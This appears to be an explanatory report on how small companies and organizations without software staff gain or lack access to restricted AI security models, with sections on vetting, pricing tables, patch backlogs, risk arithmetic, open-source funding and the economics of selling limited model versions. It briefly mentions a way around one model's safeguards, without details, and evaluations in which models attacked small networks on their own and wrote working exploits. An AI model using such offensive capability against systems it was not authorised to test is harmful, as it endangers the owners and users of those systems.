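A Team customer can turn off skills created by employees and have one person read each new skill before sharing it. In Claude Code, administrators can also stop skills from running shell commands and limit the marketplaces that developers may install from. If the reviewer needs an hour per skill and the staff want 20 skills a year, the review costs $2,000 at $100 an hour. Enterprise customers should still read the riskier skills, since Anthropic says its scan isn't a guarantee.

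### Price, staff and vetting

By late 2026, vetting was mostly not an obstacle for a small company that only wanted to use the strongest security models to find flaws in its own code. Claude Security required no vetting, so even a company that Anthropic had rejected for Defense Access could get Mythos findings by buying an Enterprise plan.

Applying for Defense Access also costs little compared with using it. If the invoicing company spends two working days on the application and the new login rules and buys 15 security keys at $30 each, the one-time cost is $2,050, about 11 percent of a year's cost on this route.

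Price keeps small companies away from the packaged scanner much more than from the model. The 20-seat minimum hurts the smallest ones most:

| People in the company | Team seats per year | Enterprise seats per year | Enterprise cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $480 | $4,800 | $2,400 |
| 5 | $1,200 | $4,800 | $960 |
| 10 | $2,400 | $4,800 | $480 |
| 15 | $3,600 | $4,800 | $320 |
| 20 | $4,800 | $4,800 | $240 |

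Because of the minimum purchase, a two-person company pays ten times as much per person as a 20-person company for the same product. It can avoid the minimum through Defense Access, which is open to Team customers and individuals, and then pay for Mythos by the token like everyone else.

Vetting still matters for tests that attack a running product. A company without a red team can't get Red Team Access by paying for it, so for this work its testing firm's application matters more than its own.

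Staff time is the hardest limit to get around, because a cheaper plan doesn't reduce it. In the example, triage and repairs take 311 hours a year. That is about 2 percent of the working time of eight programmers, which most companies could spare. In a two-person company with the same amount of code, the only programmer would spend almost eight full-time weeks on it.

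## Protection for organizations that write no software

A dental clinic, a hardware shop or a town council has no code of its own to scan, but it depends on a lot of software written by others. A council might run its website on Joomla, a free publishing system, write letters in LibreOffice and check incoming mail with the antivirus program ClamAV. Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard for open-source software lists flaws in all three. One of the Joomla flaws could let an attacker run their own code on the council's web server.

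The council can't repair Joomla. Somebody has to find the flaw, confirm it and report it to the program's maintainers, who then have to write and release a patch. The patch protects the council only when the council, or whoever looks after its website, installs it.

### From discovery to patch

Anthropic has published counts for most of these steps for the open-source projects that it scans itself. The figures it gave on 22 May 2026 cover flaws that its model had rated high or critical severity. The dashboard's figures for 2 November cover flaws of every severity.

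| Step | Serious flaws, 22 May | Fewer than the step before | All flaws, 2 November | Fewer than the step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 6,202 | | 37,966 | |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 72 percent | 6,376 | 83 percent |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 9 percent | 6,009 | 6 percent |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 | 31 percent | Not given | |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 52 percent | 5,087 | 15 percent |
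| Patched | 75 | 86 percent | 629 | 88 percent |

Most of the large drop at the top comes from the 31,590 findings that outside security firms had not yet reviewed by November. To review a finding, the firms reproduce the flaw, rate its severity again and write a report. Most findings they review are real. But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "real" includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, so not all of the 6,009 need a patch.

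Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them. These made up about 175 of the 530 reports in May and 3,225 of the 5,087 in November. Excluding them, only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings, or 31 percent, had reached a maintainer.

Most reported flaws then wait for a patch, and in May Anthropic gave three reasons. Maintainers normally get 90 days before the details become public, and most still had time left. Some patch flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic misses those patches. Many maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

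The 90-day window no longer explains much of the delay in patching. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded May totals of 1,596 reports and 97 patches across all severities. The window for those reports had closed by late August. Even if all 629 patches in the November count were for those reports, only 39 percent of them would be fixed. That maximum may be a little higher because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals. The rest of the delay must come from unannounced patches, overloaded maintainers and reports that maintainers don't think are worth fixing.

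Critics have read the same numbers more harshly. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, called the results a staggering failure and counted only 217 fixes. Poireault (2026) repeated that figure in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, took its count from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The ledger hides most details until the disclosure period ends, which may be why the dashboard's total is almost three times as high.

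Garrity also thinks the roughly 1,650 findings marked as duplicates suggest that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports sat in a queue. But Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of its own findings, so most probably show only that its models found the same flaw twice. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) provides better evidence for his worry, identifying 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

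That September analysis also shows how much sorting maintainers still have to do. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. By November, according to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, confirmed six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine. The time maintainers spend on rejected reports delays patches that others are waiting for.

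The dashboard listed 421 patches in early September and 629 in November, an increase of about 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to address the 4,458 reports without a known patch, even if Anthropic sent no more.

Glasswing's partners, who mostly repair their own software, have reported far larger numbers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, plus 5,500 from Anthropic's own scanning up to October. More than 33,000 of these were rated serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that only 33 organizations supplied data and that they had released over 9,300 patches. If each patch fixed one flaw, that is about 7 percent of all the flaws, or 28 percent of the serious ones if the partners fixed only those. Anthropic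 thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times as high.

None of these counts includes the clinic's own step, which is installing the patch. Anthropic points out that a released patch may not be widely installed, and nobody seems to have measured how many small organizations have installed the ones Glasswing produced.

### Between the patch and the clinic

A patch may pass through several companies before a clinic can install it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, that attackers could exploit over the internet without logging in. A researcher at Anthropic had reported it, and Claude had written a working attack. The kernel's developers released a four-line fix in mid-October, but most organizations get Linux from a supplier such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, which has to adapt the fix to its own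 versions. On 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their versions as vulnerable.

For about two weeks, attackers could read the fix while Ubuntu's customers had no patch to install. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins counted about 2.1 million reachable servers with the relevant feature switched on and saw scanning that seemed to target this flaw, though Hackaday had seen no mass attacks. Administrators could switch the feature off or block the unusual traffic at the firewall. Either step is easy for a specialist, but a clinic without one is unlikely to take it.

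Patches can take even longer to reach devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and built an attack that would let a criminal host a fake bank website that looked legitimate. The library's maintainers have patched the flaw, but the maker of a router that contains the library still has to include the patch in an update, and the router's owner has to install it.

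Some fixes reach paying customers first. IBM and Red Hat said in October that they had repaired more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries through a program called Lightwell, which adapts each fix to the old version a customer still runs. According to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026), the companies did not name the libraries, and everyone outside the program has to wait for the public release. A clinic can't tell whether its billing software uses one of the affected libraries, or whether the company that makes the software is in the program.

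### Why more discoveries can raise the risk

Because attackers can study a published patch, an organization that installs it late swaps a hidden flaw for a known one.

Whether the swap is a good one depends on four quantities. Let h be the daily chance that an attacker uses the flaw while it is hidden, and T the number of days it would otherwise have stayed hidden. Let k be the daily chance once the patch is public, and p the number of days the organization takes to install it. If the chances are small, discovery makes the organization less safe when

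k × p > h × T

Suppose the flaw would have stayed hidden for five years, with a one-in-a-million chance each day that an attacker would use it against this clinic. The chance of an attack over those five years would be 0.18 percent. Publication raises the daily chance to one in 10,000.

| Days to install the patch | Risk after publication | Risk if the flaw had stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 percent | 0.18 percent |
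| 14 | 0.14 percent | 0.18 percent |
| 30 | 0.30 percent | 0.18 percent |
| 180 | 1.80 percent | 0.18 percent |

With these invented numbers, the clinic is better off only if it installs the fix within about 18 days, but the result depends heavily on h. If attackers' own models made hidden flaws ten times as easy to find, the risk from leaving the flaw alone would be 1.8 percent, and even a clinic that took 180 days would roughly break even. This is the best argument for searching widely now, because a flaw left unpublished may soon be known only to attackers.

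The table covers a single flaw, and the number of flaws is growing. Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. During ten days in October when OpenAI was scanning the Linux kernel, other contributors patched more than 100 kernel flaws of the kind that let an ordinary user take over the machine. If someone has to attend to each patch, an organization that installs patches late falls further behind.

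Andrew Cullen, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, expects smaller companies to lack the capacity to handle the coming flood of updates and to face more risk than ever. The record of attacks so far shows little sign of this. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, found that by November attackers had used only two of the 442 cataloged flaws it attributes to Anthropic. But many of those entries are recent, and small victims often don't know which flaw let an attacker in.

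### The Defender Advantage Fund

Anthropic announced the Defender Advantage Fund on 21 August 2026, with $35 million in Claude credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers. According to Anthropic, the fund will support repairs to live flaws in widely used projects, automated scanning and patching that other projects can copy, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. The company planned to start with a few large pilot grants and name the recipients later.

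The money can benefit people who have never heard of it because most software contains open-source parts. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* reports that a program running in the cloud has, on average, more than 500 outside components, many of them maintained by unpaid volunteers. Suppose a grant pays for Claude to help repair one of the components in a clinic's online booking service. Once the maintainers release the repaired version and the booking company adopts it, the clinic's receptionist uses it without installing anything. If the clinic runs the booking program on its own computer, someone there has to install the update.

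The fund aims to help with patching, which TNW (2026), a technology news site, described as the real bottleneck, but its credits buy model time, and the shortage is mainly of people. If each of the 4,458 reports without a known patch took a maintainer one working day to check, fix and release, the work would take one person about 18 years. At $100 an hour, it would cost $3.6 million, roughly a tenth of the fund. Claude can shorten the work by drafting patches and tests, but a maintainer who has a day job still has to review them.

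Cash grants suit this problem better. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026), which supports open-source projects, announced $12.5 million from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In April, Anthropic donated $2.5 million to two security initiatives within the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, called such commitments a genuine start and argued for building on groups that already do this work. No one has yet published how many patches any of this money has produced.

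### Security products and service providers

Antivirus programs, mail filters and monitoring services can help even before a patch exists, because they look for the attack itself. Many small organizations already use at least one of these. As security companies build Mythos 5 into products that sort alerts, track threats and detect intrusions, a clinic could benefit through an ordinary update.

There is little evidence that such products stop more attacks. In the most concrete case, Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. A criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made spoofed phone calls, so no software patch would have prevented the fraud. The case is relevant to shops and councils, which also handle invoices by email, but it is a single success reported by the model's developer. No independent figures seem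 to exist for how many attacks these products miss or how many false alarms they raise.

A managed service provider looks after the computers of many small clients for a regular fee. Its staff may use restricted models under the developers' resale rules, but a clinic probably benefits more from prompt updates. In the example above, installing updates within 14 days instead of 180 lowers the risk from a published flaw from 1.8 percent to 0.14 percent, whether or not the provider uses AI. The clinic should ask for an update deadline in the contract. It should also ask how the provider protects its own logins, since somebody who breaks into the provider may reach every client.

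### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British government-backed certificate for organizations that meet a basic security standard. It covers firewalls, secure settings, security updates, control over who has which account, and protection against malware. Organizations must install updates for serious flaws within 14 days. For the basic certificate, they answer a questionnaire that an assessor reviews. For a more expensive version, an assessor also tests their systems.

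The British government reports that organizations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92 percent fewer cyber insurance claims. This is close to a measurement of the scheme's effect, but organizations that get certified are probably careful in other ways too, so the whole difference can't be credited to the controls. The comparison may also be a poor guide to attacks by the newest models. Even if the controls caused only half of the reduction, that would be a larger effect than anyone has shown for an AI security product.

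The 14-day limit is much looser than the NCSC's newer advice to act within hours. Automatic updates can come close to that on office computers and phones, but servers, medical equipment and old payment systems are harder to update quickly because an update may stop them from working.

### Attacks on small networks

AISI judged in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own once it had network access. Many clinics have systems like these. AISI based its judgment on simulated networks that nobody was defending, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

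The condition about access matters just as much, because a real attacker first needs a way in, such as a stolen password, a phishing email or an unpatched device that faces the internet. A small organization can take steps against each.

The open-weight Kimi K3 also finished one of the simulated attacks, in one of ten attempts, so criminals don't need Mythos Preview for this. A one-in-ten success rate is enough if attempts are cheap. If each attempt costs $50, for example, a success costs about $500, not counting the work of getting in and collecting the money. A week of an expert's time would cost far more than a small shop could pay in ransom, which has probably kept some criminals from attacking such shops. The tests show that these attacks are becoming possible and affordable, but not how often anyone carries them out.

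In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models specialized for attacks were only months away. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* that the agencies called for a response from whole organizations and all of society. In its May update, Anthropic pointed to controls that the NCSC and NIST already recommend, including secure default settings, multi-factor login and detailed logs, because they help without depending on any single patch.

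### What to do first

Ranked by the strength of the evidence, the measures open to a clinic, shop or council look like this:

| Measure | Evidence | Does it need AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login for email, remote access and administrators | Large measured reduction in stolen accounts; its absence let attackers into Colonial Pipeline | No |
| The basic controls in Cyber Essentials, including updates within 14 days | Far fewer insurance claims, though certified organizations may be more careful anyway | No |
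| Automatic updates, starting with anything that faces the internet | Tests show that AI models can turn published fixes into attacks; no count of break-ins avoided | No |
| Backups kept offline, with a practice restore | Limits the damage from ransomware but does not keep attackers out | No |
| A managed provider with a deadline for updates | Plausible, but depends on the contract; no measured effect | No |
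| Security products that use AI models | Individual cases reported by developers and vendors | Yes |

Microsoft researchers reported in 2023 that multi-factor login cut the risk of a stolen account by about 99 percent across the accounts they studied. Multi-factor login does not help when an attacker exploits a flaw in the firewall, so updates still matter.

A clinic with one free afternoon could switch on multi-factor login for its email and remote access, turn on automatic updates, and list the devices that no longer receive updates. It should replace those devices or disconnect them from the internet. If a supplier runs the clinic's software on its own servers, the clinic avoids most of the updating but depends on the supplier, as schools found with Canvas.

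The clinic can also ask its suppliers how quickly they release security patches and whether they scan their code. The supplier of a specialized booking or billing program may be a company of a dozen people whose product nobody in Project Glasswing has examined. In that case the clinic could suggest that the company apply for Defense Access.

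## Safety, scarce capacity or price: why sell a limited version

Most small companies use these models in a limited form, such as Claude Fable with its filters or a scanner that returns only findings. Developers say they limit their products to prevent misuse. Others think Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to sell Mythos to everyone, or that a limited version lets a developer charge its richest customers more. The reason matters to a customer waiting for access. If the developer fears misuse, the customer has to earn its trust. If capacity is short, the customer can wait for new data centers. If the limits are a way to charge more, the customer can pay for the better version.

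### Who gives which explanation

In August 2026 Anthropic said it wanted to extend Mythos-level defense to as many defenders as it safely could, and that its work on safeguards made wider access possible. OpenAI also presents its vetting as a precaution against misuse.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (April 2026), an essay written with David Lie, the security expert Bruce Schneier accepted that holding the model back was evidence of seriousness. But he objected that a private company was deciding alone whose systems get defended first.

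Misuse can also cost a developer money directly. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* quotes Anthropic's June announcement that the US government had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had to switch both models off for every customer, and Fable did not return until 1 July. After that, even a developer that cared only about revenue would want strict filters.

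Schneier also gave limited capacity as a reason for the April restriction. *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity*, a Financial Times commentary by Waters, reports him as saying that Anthropic was already straining to meet demand for its coding tool and could not have served everyone who wanted Mythos. Schneier evidently didn't think a capacity shortage ruled out good intentions.

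Anthropic later confirmed the shortage in the prospectus for its planned share sale, filed on 26 October, which describes the company as having “consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment”. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of the year, while training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent. All of this work draws on one shared pool, so Anthropic partly chooses how much is left for customers. Mythos was therefore short of capacity at least partly because Anthropic valued other uses more.

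Some explanations are commercial. Axios wrote in June that selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI keep hacking skills away from criminals and still earn money from stronger models as they considered selling shares to the public. In April, Fortune (2026) had already interpreted the Mythos announcement in light of Anthropic's rumored share sale, and recalled that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019. Waters adds that frightening stories increase interest in a company's models when many investors expect such models to become interchangeable. Publicity might explain the alarming announcement, but it does not explain well why a company would sell two versions of one model month after month.

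Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thinks that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments and that they also suit its business. In June he predicted that the company would offer more of its models' abilities through tools for particular jobs and restrict direct access by other companies' programs, because a customer who works inside Anthropic's own tool is harder to lose. Claude Security's move to Mythos in August fits this prediction, but since October API customers have been able to apply for Mythos in every access tier, which goes against it.

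### How a worse product can earn more

Economists studied limited versions long before AI. *Versioning Information Goods* (Varian, 1997) deals with goods such as software and films, which cost a lot to make and almost nothing to copy. Their price therefore depends on what buyers will pay, which varies. A seller would like to charge more to the buyers who would pay more, but usually can't tell who they are. It can instead use what economists call versioning, which means offering a good version at a high price and a worse one at a low price, and letting buyers choose.

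Sellers sometimes spend extra money to make the worse version of a product. Varian cites an IBM laser printer that printed five pages a minute instead of ten because IBM had added a chip to slow it down. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007), which takes its title from the term for such products, describes a DVD player on which Sharp hid a control to create a lesser model. The nineteenth-century French economist Dupuit described a similar practice on railways, which left third-class carriages without roofs. A roof cost little, but leaving it off frightened passengers who could afford second class into buying second-class tickets.

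Fable 5.2 looks a lot like a damaged good, because Anthropic does extra work to build the filters that separate it from Mythos 5.2. Two invented cases, in which copies cost nothing to produce, show when a seller gains from selling a limited version and when everyone else gains too.

In case A, ten large buyers each value the full product at 100 and the limited one at 40. A hundred small buyers each value them at 30 and 25, respectively. If the seller offers only the full product, its best price is 30, because all 110 buyers would buy it, bringing in 3,300. At a price of 100, only the large buyers would buy, bringing in 1,000.

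With two versions, the seller charges 25 for the limited one. A large buyer could gain 15 by taking that version, so it must gain at least 15 from the full product to choose it instead. The seller can therefore charge at most 85 for the full product.

| Case A | Full product only, at 30 | Full product at 85, limited version at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from 10 large buyers | 300 | 850 |
| Revenue from 100 small buyers | 3,000 | 2,500 |
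| Total revenue | 3,300 | 3,350 |
| Value left to buyers after paying | 700 | 150 |
| Total value | 4,000 | 3,500 |

The seller gives a hundred buyers a worse product so that ten others will pay more. The seller gains 50 and the buyers lose 550, with no reduction in production costs.

Case B changes only the large buyers. There are now 20, and each values the full product at 200. The seller would earn 3,600 by charging 30 for the full product and 4,000 by charging 200, so it charges 200 and the small buyers get nothing. If it adds a limited version at 25, it can charge 185 for the full one, and its revenue rises to 6,200. Total value rises from 4,000 to 6,500. The large buyers each save 15, the small ones get a product that is worth what they pay, and nobody loses. Deneckere and McAfee proved in *Damaged Goods* (1996) that damaging a product can leave nobody worse off. According to Varian,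 this happens easily when there are two distinct groups and the low-paying one would otherwise go unserved, but the conditions become much stricter with many groups.

Whether a limited version helps small buyers therefore depends on what they would get without it. *When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?* gives sellers a related rule, which compares how much of the market each version would win if sold alone. In case B, the full product alone would reach 20 of the 120 buyers and the limited one would reach all 120, so adding a limited version pays well. In case A, either product alone would reach everyone, and the second version adds only 50.

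In April 2026 small companies were in the position of case B, because without a limited version they got no Mythos-class model at all. They gained when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. By October Anthropic was willing to give vetted small firms a Mythos model, so a firm still limited to the filtered version had a better reason to complain.

The assumption that copies cost nothing is only roughly right for AI, because every answer uses computing power. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to serve customers. If both versions cost the same to run, the result in case A doesn't change, because the seller serves all 110 buyers whether it offers one version or two.

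A capacity limit has a larger effect. If the seller in case A can serve only 60 buyers, the full product at 30 earns 1,800. Selling two versions, to all ten large buyers and 50 small ones, earns at least 2,100. The gain from versioning therefore grows from 50 to at least 300. Scarce capacity and price discrimination can together explain a limited version, because a seller short of capacity has more reason to save its best product for the buyers who will pay most.

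### What would tell them apart

Waters thinks outsiders can't tell whether caution or self-interest drove Anthropic's decision. The arithmetic partly supports him, because in case A a greedy seller and a cautious one would both offer the limited version, and a customer couldn't tell them apart from the price list.

A better test is whether money alone can buy the full product. A seller that only wants to separate rich customers from poor ones will sell the best version to anyone who pays for it, and so will a seller short of capacity if the price is high enough. A seller worried about misuse will turn some paying customers away. By this test Anthropic and OpenAI look worried about misuse, because neither lets a company it has rejected direct its restricted models at any listed price.

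Vetting also undermines the pure pricing explanation. Varian shows that a seller who can see which group a buyer belongs to has no reason to damage the product. In case A, the seller would offer everyone the full product, at 100 to large buyers and 30 to small ones, and earn 4,000. Anthropic checks who its applicants are, so it could set prices by company size. This isn't conclusive, since a large company might buy through a small subsidiary, and most customers never apply.

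The opening of access between August and October gives more to go on. That Anthropic opened access at all is weak evidence, because all three explanations lead to it. By autumn its safeguards had improved, criminals could download GLM-5.3, new computing capacity was arriving, and competitors were pressing. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew only 45 percent in the third quarter, which counted as a disappointment, and says it had struggled compared with OpenAI. The details of the opening are more informative:

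| What Anthropic did | If the aim is to prevent misuse | If capacity is scarce | If the aim is to charge richer buyers more |
|---|---|---|---|
| August: let Enterprise customers scan their code with Mythos 5 | Expected, since customers can't direct the model | Odd, since scans use a lot of computing | Partly expected, but there was no surcharge |
| October: let individuals and small firms apply for Mythos | Expected, with identity checks | Expected only if capacity had grown | Odd, since cheap plans qualify |
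| October: demanded more proof for penetration testing | Expected | No reason to | Little reason to |
| Until at least late November: kept the scanner off Team plans | No obvious reason to | Possible | Expected |

The stricter rule on penetration testing is the strongest evidence for the safety explanation. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email of 2 September to an applicant at Fintable, shows that after a single approval, Anthropic would no longer block basic penetration testing, red teaming or bug bounty work by default on the account. The program then covered only Opus and Sonnet models. When Anthropic added Mythos in October, it gave the lowest tier a stronger model but moved penetration testing and red teaming to a higher tier, which requires proof of skill and background checks. A company trying to raise revenue wouldn't normally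 make its most specialized customers wait longer. The higher tier also doesn't require an expensive plan, since a pay-as-you-go API account qualifies.

There is little sign that price is the reason for the verification program. In July Anthropic described it as free and application-based, and approved Opus users got fewer refusals from a model that everyone else could also buy. However, customers who get fewer refusals will probably use and pay for more tokens.

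Scarce capacity is a weaker explanation for the autumn than for April. Anthropic opened Mythos to small firms even though the October prospectus still described a shortage and SpaceXAI, one of the largest suppliers, wasn't due to reach full delivery until December. A shortage may well have contributed to the April restriction, which covered translation and accounting as well as hacking. Safety explains restricting those harmless uses only because Anthropic had no filters ready that could separate them from attacks. The capacity explanation has another problem after June, because Fable's security filters save little computing when an older Claude model answers the requests they block.

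Anthropic's capacity to review applications did run short, whether or not its computing capacity did. Red Team reviews were running late, and some testing firms were waiting for people at Anthropic to read their applications.

Price explains most in the case of the packaged scanner, Claude Security. Only Enterprise customers can buy it, while a freelancer on a personal plan can apply to use Mythos directly. Safety can't easily explain this difference, because Anthropic argues that products with a defined output are the safest way to share Mythos. Anthropic may not have finished the Team version it promised in April, but the result is what a seller would choose if it wanted to reserve a convenient product for larger customers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 Anthropic customers each brought in at least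 $100,000 over the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier.

Anthropic's statements can't settle the matter, because it has reasons to tell different audiences different things. thezvi thinks the prospectus, written for investors, plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Its statements to the public may overstate that willingness. The company's actions are better evidence, and the prospectus discloses that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. OpenAI's motives are harder to check from outside because it has filed for a share sale only confidentially, so there are no comparable public figures on its capacity.

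### Adding the cost of misuse

So far the cases have counted only what buyers and the seller gain. Suppose that each buyer of the full product causes an average harm of h to other people, because some buyers are criminals or lose their accounts to one, and that the limited version causes none. In case A, 110 people have the full product if the seller offers only that, and ten have it if there are two versions:

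total value with the full product only = 4,000 − 110h

total value with two versions = 3,500 − 10h

Selling two versions is better when the risk to others (h) exceeds 5, which is the extra value a small buyer gets from the full product (30 instead of 25).

If one unit is $100, a small buyer values the full product at $3,000 a year. If one buyer in 10,000 uses it for an attack that does $10 million of damage, the average harm h is $1,000 per buyer, or 10 units. Selling only the full product then gives a total value of 2,900, while selling two versions gives 3,400. Limiting the product is now better for society, although the seller would have chosen it anyway to earn the extra 50.

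In case B the same 20 large buyers have the full product with or without a limited version, so misuse doesn't affect the comparison.

A developer should count only the harm it prevents by refusing. An attacker Anthropic turns away may do the same damage with an open-weight model. If half of these attackers could, h in the example falls from 10 to 5, and the case for two versions is at best evenly balanced. This is the main reason restrictions that made sense in April may be too strict a year later, whatever the motive behind them.

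A developer can also vet small buyers and sell the full product to those who pass. Suppose vetting costs w per applicant and an approved buyer still causes an average harm of r. In case A, this is better than giving the buyer the limited version if w + r is less than 5. A two-day identity check could plausibly be cheap enough. Examining a testing firm's contracts and certificates costs more, and wrongly approving a firm does more damage because it gets a model that will write exploits.

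### Harm from poor protection

The model's most important omission is the harm to other people when small buyers stay poorly protected. A small buyer's valuation includes only its own losses. If a thief steals door codes from the storage rental firm, most of the loss falls on the people whose belongings are stolen, who had no part in choosing the firm's security tools.

Suppose the firm has 2,000 customers, a break-in would cost each of them $50 on average, and the limited product leaves the yearly chance of a break-in one percentage point higher than the full one would. The expected cost to the customers is $1,000 a year, or 10 units. Call this u. The limited version may also help attackers a little, since a scanner's findings can include the steps of an attack, so let g be the average harm from that. In case A two versions are now better only when

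h > 5 + u + g

With u at 10 and g at zero, limiting the product makes sense only if misuse causes more than 15 in harm per buyer. In the example it causes 10, so total value is 2,400 with two versions and 2,900 with the full product for everyone, which reverses the conclusion. Counting only misuse leads people to favor restriction too often, while counting only poor protection has the opposite effect.

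In case B, the same omission makes the limited version look less valuable than it is, because small buyers would otherwise have no product and their customers would be even more exposed.

Schneier warns that Anthropic will miss things, and that when the flaw is in software that runs a hospital or a power grid, people who had no say will be harmed. He adds that AI models work best on the kinds of code they were trained on, such as browsers and popular open-source projects, and probably worst on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software. An attacker who knows one of those fields could make up for that weakness. Schneier therefore wants structured access for specialists in such fields as well as for large vendors. In the model's terms, u is largest for organizations whose software is obscure and whose failure hurts many people. These aren't necessarily the organizations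 that would pay most for the full product, so a seller that sorts customers by price could easily leave a rural hospital's supplier with the limited version.

*Market Segmentation for Information Goods with Network Externalities* extends the theory of versioning to buyers who affect one another, and finds that these effects are critical to how a seller should version a product. The paper studies software that becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Security has a similar effect, since a supplier that repairs its code protects every client. Those clients don't pay the AI developer for that protection, so the developer has no commercial reason to take it into account. The credits that Anthropic and OpenAI give to open-source maintainers and some critical organizations partly fill this gap.

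The cases also assume a single seller. If a rival offers small buyers the full product for 30, the seller in case A can't keep charging large buyers 85. Such competition weakens limits set for pricing reasons, and it can also weaken limits set for good safety reasons, because a careful developer loses customers to a careless one.

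## What the split does to security vendors

In April 2026, Anthropic opened its own scanner to Enterprise customers while CrowdStrike, Microsoft and four other security companies were building the scanner's underlying model into their products. A vendor in this position buys its most important component from a competitor. If that component is a restricted model, the competitor also decides whether the vendor can have access to it and whether the vendor can use it for paying customers.

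OpenAI has moved into the vendors' market through acquisitions. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI’s Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* (2026) reports that in March OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, a startup whose tools test AI systems for weaknesses. According to OpenAI, more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used the tools. OpenAI promised to keep them open source but planned to build the technology into its own platform for AI agents. In October, according to Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal*, The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to buy Trail of Bits, whose engineers had reviewed findings for Patch the Planet. Trail of Bits had also written security add-ons for Claude Code earlier in the year, so the purchase would give OpenAI a firm that builds tools for Anthropic's customers.

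### Competing with a supplier

Suppose a vendor has permission to build Mythos 5.2 into a scanner and wants to sell it to the 15-person invoicing company. A year of monthly full scans uses an estimated $5,760 in tokens at list price, whether the vendor or Anthropic runs the scans. With Claude Security, the company pays that plus $4,800 for seats. The vendor can match that $10,560 total only if $4,800 covers its software, support, sales staff and profit. A customer that already has an Enterprise plan for other reasons pays Anthropic only for the tokens, so anything the vendor charges beyond tokens is an extra cost.

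Anthropic could make this harder with what economists call a margin squeeze. If the average margin of about 85 percent that Tom's Hardware calculated applies here, the scans cost Anthropic about $860 to run. It could sell them for $3,000 and still cover its costs, while the vendor would pay $5,760 for tokens alone unless it had negotiated a discount.

Anthropic's list prices for tokens are the same for vendors and for its own scanning customers. But the scanning credits it has offered eligible Enterprise customers act somewhat like a price squeeze on vendors while they last. It is unclear whether vendors get anything comparable.

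Anthropic also holds some of its competitors' data, since it accepts constrained products only from vendors that let it retain their traffic.

Developers also need vendors to reach customers. In April Anthropic wrote that much of Claude Security's reach came through the platforms and service firms that security teams already rely on. Accenture, BCG, Deloitte, Infosys and PwC were helping customers use Claude for vulnerability management, code review and incident response. A developer that undercut its partners too aggressively could lose that route to customers.

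Model prices have also moved in the vendors' favor. Anthropic priced Mythos 5.2 at 20 percent less than Mythos 5.1, although Waters warned in April that scarce access could end the long fall in prices.

### Partners, verified vendors and everyone else

How exposed a vendor is depends largely on how it got its model:

| | Large partners | Vendors admitted through verification | Vendors using only public or open-weight models |
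|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks | ArmorCode, Cycode, Ridge Security, Secure.com | Companies that haven't applied or haven't passed |
| Route to the model | The developer chose them | Application and review | Payment by the token, or a free download |
| Use for customers | Under partnership agreements | Needs approval for each product or service | Allowed within the safeguards or the license |
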